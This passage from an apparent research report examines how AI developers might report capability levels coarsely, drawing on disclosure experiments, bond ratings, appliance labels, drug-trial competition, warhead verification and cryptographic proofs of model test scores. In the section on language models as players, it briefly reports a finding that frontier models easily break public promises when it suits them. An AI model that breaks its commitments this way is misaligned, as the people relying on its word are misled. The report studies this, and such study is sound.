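A developer could still use the rule. If its step were 20 points and it had last announced 40, it would say nothing more until it reached 60. It would make at most five announcements over the whole scale, and smaller improvements would stay hidden. But the rival would always know the level to within 20 points. The Ladder is designed to publish accurate levels while protecting the test, whereas a developer wants to protect the level. The announcement dates would also reveal something about the developer's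 pace of improvement.

The rule also weakens if there is more than one source. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Similarly, if a developer announces at 40, 60 and 80 and an outside evaluator announces at 50, 70 and 90, anyone who follows both knows the level to within 10 points.

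### Knowing that it can be done

Coarser reporting does not hide that a capability is possible. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes a *data hazard*, such as the blueprint of a bomb, from an *idea hazard*, where the general idea is dangerous without the details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can make it more likely that somebody else will succeed.

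Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has some capability, and that otherwise the capability is out of everyone's reach. A programme to copy it would cost 30 and, if the capability is possible, bring in 50 on average. The rival therefore expects to lose 25 and doesn't start. If it then believes a report that the developer has the capability, it expects to gain 20, whether the report gives a score, a band or a single word.

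To avoid this, a report would have to be one that developers might give whether or not they have the capability. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra was a report of this kind. If developers always say this when they have the capability, and say it 20% of the time when they don't, the rival's estimate of the probability that the developer has it rises only to 36%, and the rival still stays out. But defenders who read the statement are no surer than the rival, and may be slower to act.

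The first developer to report a new kind of capability reveals that it is possible, so later reports of the same capability leak nothing more on that point.

The choice of thresholds may also reveal information before any model has crossed one. Bostrom calls this an *attention hazard*. There are countless ways to do harm, so a defender who concentrates on viral attacks may show an adversary that viruses are worth looking into. Hiding the subject can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable. A developer that stopped reporting on a field it had always covered would run that risk.

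Secrecy about the details may not last either. Norbert Wiener wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the spread of any scientific secret is "merely a matter of time", and that a decade is a long time in this game. Bostrom suggests that secrets might leak faster as the leader's advantage grows, and that it may be infeasible to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. In that case, a leader that introduced new generations faster would speed up both sides without increasing its lead.

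## Laboratory experiments on vague and pass-fail disclosure

The theory of coarse disclosure assumes that listeners can work out why a sender with known motives chose a particular report. Economists test this by paying volunteers to play disclosure games. A sender sees a number or a colour and reports on it, and a receiver then guesses what it was. The receiver earns more if the guess is accurate, while the sender earns more if the guess is a high number or a particular colour.

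### Committing to a reporting rule

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) had 384 New York University undergraduates play a version of the prosecutor and judge problem. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Before the draw, the sender publicly chooses a reporting rule. In theory, the sender's best rule is to say "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. A receiver who hears "red" then faces even odds, as the judge does.

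The experiment varied how firmly the rule bound the sender. In some versions the rule always applied. In others, the sender could secretly revise it after seeing the ball, and the announced rule applied only 80% or 20% of the time. The experiment also varied whether senders could lie about the colour or only keep quiet about it.

The table shows how informative the reports were, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A correlation of 1 means the reports fully reveal the colour, and 0 means they reveal nothing about it.

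| Chance that the announced rule applies | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders can only hide: predicted | Senders can only hide: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, commitment made reports more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could only hide the colour. But the second effect was about a quarter of the predicted size. The theory also predicts no difference between the two settings under full commitment, yet reports were more than twice as informative when senders couldn't lie.

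Fréchette and colleagues trace much of this gap to "commitment-blind" senders, who choose a binding rule as if it didn't bind them. These senders always say "red" when lying is possible, so receivers learn nothing, but prove every red ball is red when it isn't, so receivers learn everything. In the versions with 80% commitment, about three in ten of the senders' strategies fitted this description.

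Part of the explanation may be that the best rule is strange when senders can't lie. They should stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, so that silence becomes the persuasive message. Fréchette and colleagues also describe two experiments with simpler choices, in which most senders, or the average one, came close to the best strategy. An AI developer with time and advisers would probably make fewer such mistakes than a student.

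Senders who could depart from their announced rules usually did. In the version with lying and 80% commitment, informativeness was 0.43 for the announced rules and 0.02 for the rules senders switched to after seeing the ball. Receivers seem to have expected this. When a "red" message would have made red the more likely colour under the announced rule, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often with full commitment than with 20% commitment.

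Receivers differed in how sure they had to be before switching to "red", whereas the theory assumes they all switch at even odds. A sender therefore did best by leaving a margin above even odds. By Fréchette and colleagues' estimates, when lying was possible, the best rule against these receivers had an informativeness of 0.60 instead of 0.50, leaving the receiver 57% sure of red. When senders could only hide the colour, the figure was 71%. Some blurring still earned the sender more than full disclosure, and full disclosure earned more than saying nothing useful. If real rivals vary as these students did, a developer in the 0-to-100 example should set its pass mark above 20.

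### Reading silence

Unravelling requires receivers to be fully suspicious of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended closely on those predictions.

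In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) repeated this kind of game with 78 people in Munich over 15 rounds. The sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5 and could disclose it exactly or say nothing. Senders almost never disclosed a 0 or a 1. They disclosed a 2 about 40% of the time, and higher numbers more than 80% of the time.

When levels are converted to a scale of 0 to 100, silent senders averaged 25, and receivers guessed 33. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would have guessed 50, so receivers lowered their guesses by about two thirds as much as they should have. This was enough to get most strong senders to disclose, but weak senders still gained by staying silent.

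Some older experiments found complete unravelling after enough rounds. Deversi and colleagues caution that something other than individual suspicion may explain this result, because several receivers took part in auctions in those experiments.

A developer's silence about automated research is more noticeable if the developer reports on cyberattack and biology than if it reports nothing. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment on this kind of selective disclosure. It suggests that seeing a sender's choices about several attributes at once may help receivers work out what the hidden ones mean, and that senders who anticipate this may disclose more.

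### "At least" claims

Another 80 people in the Munich experiment played a version in which senders could be vague by reporting any range, as long as it included their true number. A sender with a 2, for example, could report "2 to 5", which amounts to saying "at least 2".

Most senders with a 3 or higher gave a range that started at their own number and ended at 5. Those with a 2 learned to do the same after the first few rounds, while many with a 1 kept saying nothing.

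Some receivers guessed the bottom of the range, which is the right inference if every sender picks the most flattering claim available. Others guessed the middle, as if the sender had picked the range without a motive. Across both versions of the game, Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive.

On average, receivers guessed that the number was a quarter of the way up the range, but it was actually about an eighth of the way up. If the same proportions held for a claim of "above 40" on the 0-to-100 scale, receivers would guess 55 on average, and the true level would average 48.

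On average, people trust claims like "at least 2" too much, but a careful listener can learn a lot from them. A sophisticated receiver who heard "at least 2" guessed 2 and was usually close. A developer that picks its threshold after seeing its score may impress the public while telling a skilled rival almost exactly what it scored. Committing to the threshold in advance would give that rival less information.

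Senders also reported more often when they could be vague, disclosing something 75% of the time, compared with 51.5% when they had to be exact. According to the model behind the experiment, allowing vagueness helps sophisticated receivers, who can see through a vague claim but can't tell silent senders apart. Naive receivers do better when senders must be exact. In the model, requiring exactness also reduces the average error across all receivers, whatever the share of naive ones. If 43% are naive, the typical error on a 0-to-100 scale falls from about 20 points to about 16.

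Experimental support for that last prediction is mixed. Requiring exactness reduced naive receivers' errors by about 5 points on the 0-to-100 scale. The effects on sophisticated receivers and on all receivers together were not statistically significant. The overall effect became significant when Deversi and colleagues kept only the 70% of interactions in which senders followed the theory, a restriction they chose after seeing the data. They argue that firms make fewer mistakes than student senders, and they find a similar pattern when they compare senders who had the same number.

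Receivers' naivety varied across experiments with other rules. In an experiment by Li and Schipper, senders could disclose any set of possibilities that included the truth, and players took both roles in turn. Deversi and colleagues report that both senders and receivers in that experiment showed a high level of strategic reasoning. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, senders with intermediate information sometimes used vague messages, and receivers drew the wrong conclusions from them.

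Listeners also seem to trust unsupported claims too much. Fréchette and colleagues cite cheap-talk experiments by Cai and Wang in which senders revealed more of the truth than theory predicts, and receivers still believed them too readily.

### Complexity as a substitute for vagueness

A sender who must disclose everything can still make the information hard to work out. Jin, Luca and Martin studied this in *Complex Disclosure* (2018) with 294 people over 30 rounds. The sender saw a number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could present it as a sum of up to 20 numbers. The receiver had a minute to work out the original number.

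In theory, every sender whose number is above 1 has a reason to report it simply. But over half the time, senders used a sum of more than five numbers. As the rounds went on, they tended to report 8 or more simply and to hide 3 or less in a long sum. For numbers in between, they used sums of 15 or more numbers about a third of the time. This helped senders, because receivers guessed too high when the true number was low or in the middle.

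Receivers knew that senders used long sums to hide bad news. According to their answers in a later questionnaire, they erred by overrating their own arithmetic. A receiver who got a total of 7 but realised it might be a miscalculation would guess lower, since senders with a real 7 had less reason to hide it, whereas an overconfident receiver guessed 7. The published version of *Complex Disclosure* says more cautiously that the errors could come from either overconfidence or naivety about senders.

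Analysts at a rival laboratory would have a calculator and weeks to read a long technical report. They could still be too confident about what a large set of benchmark results implies, which is harder to work out than the sum of 20 numbers.

### Whether feedback corrects the errors

Feedback helps more when senders stay silent than when they send complex reports. In their experiment on silence, Jin and colleagues say that immediate, repeated feedback was crucial for behaviour to converge towards full disclosure. In the experiment on complex reports, players learned the true number after every round, yet senders kept using long sums and profiting from them.

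In a Munich experiment where players saw the true number each round, receivers guessed lower over time when senders withheld the exact number, but they still guessed too high at the end in both versions of the game. When senders could be vague, the average guess after a vague report or silence fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five. When senders had to be exact or silent, the average guess after silence fell from 38% to 27%.

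A rival in an AI race gets much less practice than the subjects in these experiments. It may hear only a few announcements a year from each developer and may never learn the true capability level. Behavior in the early rounds therefore probably predicts an inexperienced rival's behavior better than behavior in later rounds, although the rival can get some of the missing feedback from a released model.

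### Language models as players

Researchers have started to put language models in these games, but few results so far bear on coarse disclosure. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tests models in games based on Bayesian persuasion. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, persuaded receivers substantially more and were better at adapting what they disclosed. Models released since then are far more capable, so a developer could plausibly use one to design its announcements, and a rival could use one to interpret them.

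Such players may be bad at keeping commitments. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that frontier models easily break public promises when it is in their interest, much as the students did when they could revise their rules.

Language models are not yet a reliable substitute for human subjects. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) is an attempt to make them play these games more like people do.

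### What students can't show about rival states

The players in these experiments earned an average of about €15 in Munich and $37 in New York, and they had only the sender's report to judge by. A government can study one claim for months and check it against intercepted messages, chip purchases and staff movements. That should make it more like the sophisticated receivers, who trusted vague claims less and learned more from them. But none of these experiments tested experts, and expertise could also lead to the overconfidence that made complex reports effective.

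The receivers also knew which way to discount a report, because the sender always wanted a higher guess. A rival state can't be sure which way to discount a developer's report, because the developer may want to look either stronger or weaker than it is. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet varied senders' incentives in an experiment that Deversi and colleagues summarise. Receivers did worse when the incentives were circular, either because two types of sender each wanted to pass for the other or because a longer chain of types led back to the first.

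High stakes also change what counts as a sensible guess. In the games with numbers, guessing 10 points too high reduced a receiver's payoff as much as guessing 10 points too low. A state that fears a surprise attack may prefer to overestimate a developer's capabilities, while one that fears wasting money on a race may prefer to underestimate them. If such a state overreacted to an announcement, an observer could not conclude that it had believed the announcement too readily.

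The experiments also don't test the case most like a published safety framework, in which a developer fixes several thresholds in advance and later reports which ones its model has crossed. In the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, senders could commit in advance but had only two colours to report. The Munich senders had six levels, but they chose their wording after seeing the number.

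## Field evidence from ratings, stress tests and drug trials

Unlike the student volunteers, bond investors and drug companies have expertise, a lot of money at stake and other sources of information. Institutions occasionally make their grades finer, withdraw a label or force companies to publish more, which lets economists measure how prices or competitors respond. The evidence from finance and appliances is mostly about whether people believe a coarse grade, while the evidence from drug development is about how competitors respond to one another's partial news.

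### When Moody's made its grades finer

In April 1982, the rating agency Moody's split its broad grades into narrower ones, so that a bond rated A became A1, A2 or A3. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, used this change to test whether ratings give investors new information. Ratings usually change when a company's fortunes change, so it is hard to tell which of the two affected the price. In 1982, Moody's regraded every bond at once, without warning, and the companies' risks had not changed. Mora and Aintablian (2006), in *A Fabricated Ceiling?*, knew of no other study of a change in rating procedure that reflected only rating information.

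When the new grade was better than investors expected, the company's bonds gained value and its shares lost value. When it was worse, the opposite happened. The company's total value stayed the same either way.

An example shows why bonds and shares would move in opposite directions. Suppose a company owes 80, and investors think its assets are equally likely to end up worth 60 or 140. Lenders will receive 60 or 80, so the debt is worth 70. Shareholders will receive nothing or 60, so the shares are worth 30. If a finer grade convinces investors that the assets will end up worth 90 or 110 instead, the debt is worth 80 and the shares 20. The company is still worth 100, but investors now think it is less risky. Option prices fitted this explanation, since they implied smaller future swings in the share price after good news and larger ones after bad news.

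Investors therefore believed the finer grades and had not already worked out all the information in them. The main weakness of the test is that Kliger and Sarig had to estimate which grade investors expected for each bond. Ratings can also affect prices without giving investors new information, for example if regulations restrict which grades of bonds banks may hold.

The first corporate bond ratings avoid that second problem. In 1909, John Moody published a book that gave letter grades to most listed railroad bonds. The grades had no regulatory force, and public information explained most of them. Even so, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that investors demanded higher yields on bonds that Moody graded lower than their market prices implied. Rated bonds also became cheaper to trade, because the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices narrowed. Dealers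 widen that gap when they fear the other side knows more than they do. The trading-cost result depends on a statistical method that isolates the effect of being rated, and the method works only if whatever it uses to predict which bonds Moody rated didn't affect trading costs in some other way.

When the 1982 change split the old A grade, bonds at the bottom of it lost value although their issuers had done nothing. A developer that relies on a broad capability band faces a similar risk. If a certifier or regulator later splits the band, it will reveal something about every developer in it, including those that have announced nothing new.

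### What stress tests added

In 2009, American regulators ran stress tests to see whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could withstand a deeper recession. They found that ten needed more capital, and published how much. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, studied share prices around the announcement. They found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short, so the new information was the size of the shortfalls. Banks with larger shortfalls than expected lost value.

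These investors would thus have learned little from a pass-or-fail announcement. But there were only 19 banks, and the results came during a financial crisis. The government had also offered capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, so share prices may have reflected what investors expected of the rescue as well as what they learned about the banks.

An intelligence agency that already suspects a developer has crossed a threshold is in a similar position to these investors. A "yes" would change its beliefs very little, while learning the margin would change them much more. A coarse report may therefore be too weak to impress the agency, but it may also reveal very little about a lead the developer wants to hide.

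### Products that stop at the threshold

Appliance buyers can see a coarse grade and a fine one side by side. American refrigerators carry the detailed EnergyGuide label, and efficient ones may also carry the Energy Star. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, combined government records of refrigerators on sale from 2003 to 2011 with a large retailer's sales data.

From April 2008, a refrigerator had to use 20% less electricity than the legal maximum to earn the Energy Star label. The requirement had been 15% since 2004 and 10% before that. Under each requirement, most models only just met either the legal maximum or the Energy Star limit. Few used less electricity than the Energy Star limit allowed, except when the government had announced a stricter limit for the following year.

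This bunching makes the label much more precise than it looks. It officially means "at least 20% better", but a buyer who knows how manufacturers behave can read it as "20% better". Similarly, a capability threshold conceals a developer's level only if developers don't aim for it. Suppose a label means "above 60" on the 0-to-100 scale. If developers above the threshold are spread evenly, they average 80. If four fifths of them stop just above 60 and the rest are spread evenly, they average about 64.

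Clothes washers and dishwashers clustered less tightly at the limit. Their requirements combine energy and water use, which Houde suggests makes them harder to hit exactly. AI developers have even less control over how capable a model turns out to be. They may also have the opposite incentive, because crossing a danger threshold can oblige them to add expensive safeguards. In that case, any bunching would be just below the threshold.

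Houde estimated the star's value in three ways. The limit became stricter in 2008, and 1,193 of the 2,752 models in the retailer's data lost their stars without any physical change. In 2010, a problem with the energy tests of 21 models came to light and they unexpectedly lost their stars; 16 of them were in the data. Houde also found 50 pairs of refrigerators that looked identical to a shopper but differed in energy use and, in many cases, in whether they had a star.

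| Comparison | Effect of the star on the manufacturer's list price | Effect on the price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit in 2008 | 1.1–5.9% | 0.3–3.0% |
| Testing problem in 2010 | 5.7–6.5% | 1.4–4.1% |
| Matching pairs (difference in markup) | 0.9–1.5 points | 1.6–2.6 points |

Each comparison has a flaw. In 2008, the models that lost their stars became cheaper relative to other models mainly because the other models' prices rose, and the recession may have contributed to that. In 2010, the affected models' EnergyGuide labels changed too, so buyers saw two unfavourable changes at once. The effect on the price paid also faded after about 12 weeks. The pairs avoid both problems, but two models that look the same in a catalogue may still differ in ways that matter to buyers. Even so, all three methods give a premium of a few per cent for the star.

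Buyers were paying for a label that nobody checked very closely. Until 2010, manufacturers could usually certify a product by sending the government a list of qualifying models. The government introduced independent testing after its own auditors found the labelling programme too lenient.

The coarse label can also distract people from better information. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, found that the star may prompt some refrigerator buyers to consider energy use but may lead others to stop reading the more accurate figures. A public warning about an AI model could have the same mixed effect on the general public. A rival laboratory would be more like the buyers who read the detailed label, so adding a simple grade to published scores would do little to limit what it learned.

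### What competitors learn from a failed trial

Drug companies have to register most clinical trials publicly, so researchers can see what each company was working on when news about a competitor arrived. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed more than 10,600 projects, each covering one drug for one disease, that entered phase II between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger measured how often companies abandoned a project in the six months after a competitor abandoned a related one, and compared this with the rate for projects of the same age and for the same disease where there had been no such news.

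Companies abandoned 1.2% of projects in an average quarter. After a competitor's drug failed, that rate rose by 109% if the two drugs were for the same disease and acted on the body in the same way, and by 17% if they acted in the same way but were for different diseases. If the drugs shared only the disease, the failure made no significant difference on average, but it made companies with few other competitors more likely to continue.

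Companies therefore responded more to what the failure implied about their own technology than to the prospect of a larger market share, even though the news was often coarse. A company might announce only that it had stopped development, and detailed results could take years to appear, if they appeared at all. In 2018, Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of a drug of the same type, citing a competitor's failure as part of the reason. Bristol-Myers ended three such trials, although it had obtained its drug in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

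The main threat to Krieger's conclusion is that similar drugs may fail at around the same time for the same reason. To check this, Krieger looked only at projects in their early quarters, when most would not yet have had results of their own, and found effects of similar size. Abandonment also didn't rise before the competitor's announcement. These checks make a coincidence unlikely, though they can't rule out that both companies privately received warning signs at the same time.

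Companies with more evidence of their own responded less to competitors' failures. They showed no significant response in projects that had reached phase III, the final stage of testing, when a competitor's drug failed in phase II. An AI laboratory that has already run a similar experiment should likewise learn less from an announcement than a newcomer would.

### What competitors do when a trial succeeds

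*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, compared how companies responded to phase II successes and failures. A success is closer than a failure to what an AI developer announces when its model crosses a threshold. The table shows how the probability of starting a new phase II trial changed, in percentage points, after a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the number of successes or failures.

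| Competitors' results | Drugs that work in the same way | Drugs in the same therapeutic class |
|---|---|---|
| More successes | +1.65 | −1.08 |
| More failures | −1.17 | +1.86 |

Companies pursue an approach after another drug with the same mechanism succeeds, because the success shows that the approach works, but they hold back when a competing drug succeeds in the same therapeutic class, because the market becomes less attractive. Drug development therefore shows both forces in the race models. Which one dominates depends on whether companies learn more from the news about the technology or about the value of the remaining market.

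Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used project-level data to study how companies respond when a competitor discloses that it has started an early-phase trial. This disclosure is a kind of threshold report, since it shows that a drug has got through laboratory work but not how good it is. Companies invested less in a disease area after a strong competitor made such a disclosure and more after a weak one did.

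Zhang's result suggests that listeners use what they know about a source to fill in what its coarse report leaves out. A rival might take "above 70" to mean 90 if it came from a laboratory with a long record of leading, and be deterred. If it came from a weaker laboratory, the rival might take it to mean 71 and conclude that the goal is easier to reach than it had thought. But companies choose when to disclose, and a strong company may enter an area just as others have unrelated reasons to leave, so some of the difference could come from the areas rather than the announcements.

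### When the rules require more detail

American law has twice increased how much drug companies must reveal. A 2007 law required them to publish the results of many trials. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, by Hsu, Lee and colleagues, reports that companies then suspended more projects and started fewer, mainly because they were learning from one another's failures. To separate the law's effect from other trends, they compared projects that had more information available before the law with projects that had less. NEOMA, a French business school, describes research finding that a halted trial encouraged other companies to launch more of their own before the rules changed, but that learning from the failure became the stronger influence afterwards.

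That finding would matter for coarse disclosure because it implies that adding detail can reverse how competitors react to the same event. But the evidence is inconsistent. Krieger found that companies gave up after a competitor's bare announcement too, in data covering ten years before the law and seven years after.

A stricter rule took effect in 2017. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of phase II trials with results published within two years of completion rose from 68% to 78%. Most of the increase came from failed trials, whose reporting rate rose from 60% to 75%. Companies also developed drugs more slowly. The median length of a phase II trial rose from about 700 days to 900, and the share of phase I trials followed by another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%.

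Cunningham and colleagues argue that companies were waiting to see their competitors' results before spending more. Comparing trials before and after the rule can't prove this, since costs or trial methods may also have changed. Their better evidence is that, from 2017, companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. They found no such pattern before the rule.

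Such delays are a drawback in medicine, but they could make everyone safer in an AI race if a rival chose to wait for useful results it expected from a developer. A coarse report would give the rival less reason to wait. Waiting also makes sense only if being late wouldn't set the rival back too much, which a state that fears falling permanently behind may doubt.

### Falling silent as competition increases

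Companies decide what to reveal with these reactions in mind. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a company 13% less likely to report its own trial results. According to the 2022 version of the study, the data cover trials begun between 2007 and 2019. That version compares diseases for which regulators had approved a promising new drug with diseases still without one. The exact date of an approval is hard to predict, so it should have little to do with the other trials under way at the time.

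The biggest threat to this design is that new approvals may change which drugs companies test, in which case a drop in reporting could reflect worse results rather than more secrecy. Kao found little change in the projects companies pursued. Reporting fell for both strong and weak projects, so an unreported result wasn't clearly a bad one, which fits the models in which disclosure is costly. Competition also affected reporting more for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones, as one would expect if companies were protecting profits.

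Leading companies may behave differently. HEC Paris' *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation* (2025) describes research by Vedran Capkun and Yin Wang, who found that intense competition reduces disclosure unless the company is ahead, and that companies disclose more when they risk being undervalued. Both findings fit the idea that companies disclose to advertise a lead or correct an underestimate.

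Patent announcements provide evidence from outside the drug industry. A company that announces a pending patent reveals that it has an invention, but the application usually stays secret for 18 months. In *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025) collected 1,797 American press releases of this kind from 2015 to 2021 and asked in which industries companies issue them.

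In 35% of industries where a company does best to back off when a competitor becomes more aggressive, at least one company announced a pending patent. The figure was 30% in industries where a company does best to respond in kind. After allowing for the share of very small firms and the similarity of companies' products, the estimates imply that the odds of an announcement are about 40% lower in a typical industry of the second kind. Announcements were also rarer where companies' products were more alike. Angenendt and Ganglmair treat that similarity as a sign that one company's success makes another's more likely, in which case an announcement could encourage competitors to invest.

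This evidence is weaker than the drug studies because it compares industries at one time, and those industries differ in many other ways. Similar product descriptions are also only a rough guide to whether companies' research succeeds or fails together. The data show who announces but not how competitors respond, so they can't confirm that companies stay quiet for fear of encouraging a competitor.

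### How far these markets resemble AI

In Krieger's data, a competitor's failure encouraged other drug companies only where competition was low. Frontier AI has few leading developers, so they may react more strongly to one another's position than the average drug company does.

AI developers also test their models privately and build them in broadly similar ways, so one developer's success is evidence that another's approach will work, much as with two drugs that share a mechanism. In drug development, news of such successes encouraged competitors. The first report of a new capability probably has the largest effect. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) find in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs later.

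The evidence on credibility applies less well to AI. Rating agencies grade the same issuers repeatedly, and defaults eventually expose bad grades. An AI evaluator may grade only a few models a year, and there may never be an event that shows whether it was right. Investors did respond to John Moody's grades when he had no record as a rater, but they could check those grades against public information about the railroads. A rival government has much less information to check a claim about a secret model against.

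Liability is another difference. An American drug company that invents a trial result risks penalties and lawsuits, which makes its statements more believable, although weak enforcement has let many companies stay silent. If a government exaggerates its AI capabilities, there is no court its rival would trust to punish it.

AI also lacks an established certifier whose grades rival states accept, and a measure as settled as kilowatt-hours a year. Even though refrigerators had such a measure, the faulty ones of 2010 kept their stars until a competing manufacturer reported them. Competitors can't buy and test an unreleased AI model as they can a refrigerator.

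## Yes-or-no verification in warhead inspection and AI testing

Rival states faced this problem with nuclear warheads long before AI. In 1996, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative, a six-year effort to let the agency check plutonium from weapons programmes without learning how the weapons were made. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, writes that the technique must give inspectors no chance of learning design secrets but let them learn enough for the check to be credible and independent.

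### Pass-or-fail lights

The experts designed a system called AVNG, which checks three attributes of an object: whether it contains plutonium, whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below an agreed threshold, and whether its mass of plutonium is above another.

AVNG does this by measuring neutrons and gamma rays. The raw readings could reveal the weapon's design, so the system keeps them behind an *information barrier*. According to *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation*, the detectors and the equipment that compares readings with thresholds sit entirely inside the barrier. The operator can reach only the controls, the power supply and the display, which can be as simple as a green or red light.

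Inspectors learn very little from a green light they expected. If they are already 90% sure that an object will pass all three checks, a pass gives them only 0.15 bits of information.

American scientists demonstrated a similar system to a Russian delegation. They first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the readings visible, to show that the equipment worked. Then they switched to secure mode and measured a nuclear weapon component. Afterwards they let the Russians choose one of the unclassified samples and measured it again in secure mode, to show that the results were consistent. They also showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

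The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, and political changes in both countries kept it from becoming a working inspection system. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated an AVNG prototype in 2009.

### Trusting the box

The host, which owns the weapon, has to be sure that the box doesn't secretly store or transmit the readings, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged the green light to come on whatever the readings are. If either side builds the box alone, the other may suspect a hidden function. The inspectors also can't check the box by looking at the readings from a real weapon.

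Testing the box on known samples helps, but the samples have to be unclassified and may be quite unlike the real objects. A rigged box could measure the samples correctly and give false results only for weapons. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and harder for either side to approve, and may reduce confidence in future agreements.

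The three attributes are also so broad that any object with enough plutonium of the right kind would pass, whether or not it came from a warhead.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

Inspectors can instead compare an object with a *template*, a reference item they accept as genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston found a way to do this without recording the secret. Their method is a physical version of a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

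The inspectors send a beam of neutrons through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. Suppose each detector would count 5,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and one of them would count 1,800 behind the reference item. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads that detector with a count of 3,200. An identical object adds 1,800, so the total is 5,000. The host loads the other detectors in the same way, so an identical object produces a uniform picture that contains no trace of the design. If the host has removed material and 2,100 neutrons get through, the total is 5,300. That is 300 too many, far more than the normal random variation of about 70.

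A dishonest host could load one set of detectors to match the real item and another to match a fake. The inspectors therefore choose at random which set to use on which item, and the trick fails half the time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, since the host would have a 1-in-32 chance of guessing right five times in a row.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) uses simulations, not tests on real warheads, to show that its method can detect missing material while revealing nothing about a genuine item. The method shows only that two objects match, so if the reference item is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Inspectors therefore need some other reason to trust the reference item, such as having picked it themselves from a deployed missile.

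### Proving a model's test score

An AI developer can use a cryptographic proof instead of a physical box. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) show in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* how to prove a model's performance on a test while keeping its weights secret. They use zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that someone carried out a calculation correctly.

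The developer first converts the model into a long list of arithmetic steps and publishes a *hash* of the weights, a short fingerprint that identifies them without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test as usual. For each question, it produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint gave that answer.

If the developer published all these proofs together, readers would see every answer. They could use the answers to train a copy of the model or work out more detailed results than the developer meant to reveal. South and colleagues describe an extra proof that combines the answers and reveals only the overall score. A further step could compare the score with a threshold and reveal only that it is above the threshold, which would give a rival a verified coarse report.

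Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. The table shows the resources needed to prove a single output for three of the models South and colleagues tried. The proving key is a file the developer needs to produce proofs.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
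| Small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 219 GB |

The language model is slower than the larger image generator partly because it performs about four times as many operations. It also needs a separate proof for each token (a short piece of text) that it writes. A test with 500 one-token answers would take about 16 days to prove, although several machines could share the work.

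South and colleagues wrote that such costs ruled out frontier models at the time. Their tool works for almost any kind of model, and they point to faster systems built for particular large language models, such as zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024). The table therefore shows what one general tool could do in 2024, not the limit of what is possible now.

The proof can reveal a little more than the score. In South and colleagues' system, it also reveals the model's general architecture. Proof files grow with the number of operations, so their size may give some indication of the model's size.

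This system also has a milder version of the problem of who built the box. It depends on random numbers that someone has to generate and then destroy, because anyone who kept them could undermine the proofs. Many people contribute to the numbers, and the system is safe as long as at least one of them destroys their part, so a suspicious state could contribute and destroy its own part.

### Testing inside secure hardware

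The other approach is closer to the warhead inspectors' box. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run the test in an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. An audit has four steps:

1. The enclave starts up with published software, and the chip signs a statement of exactly what is running.
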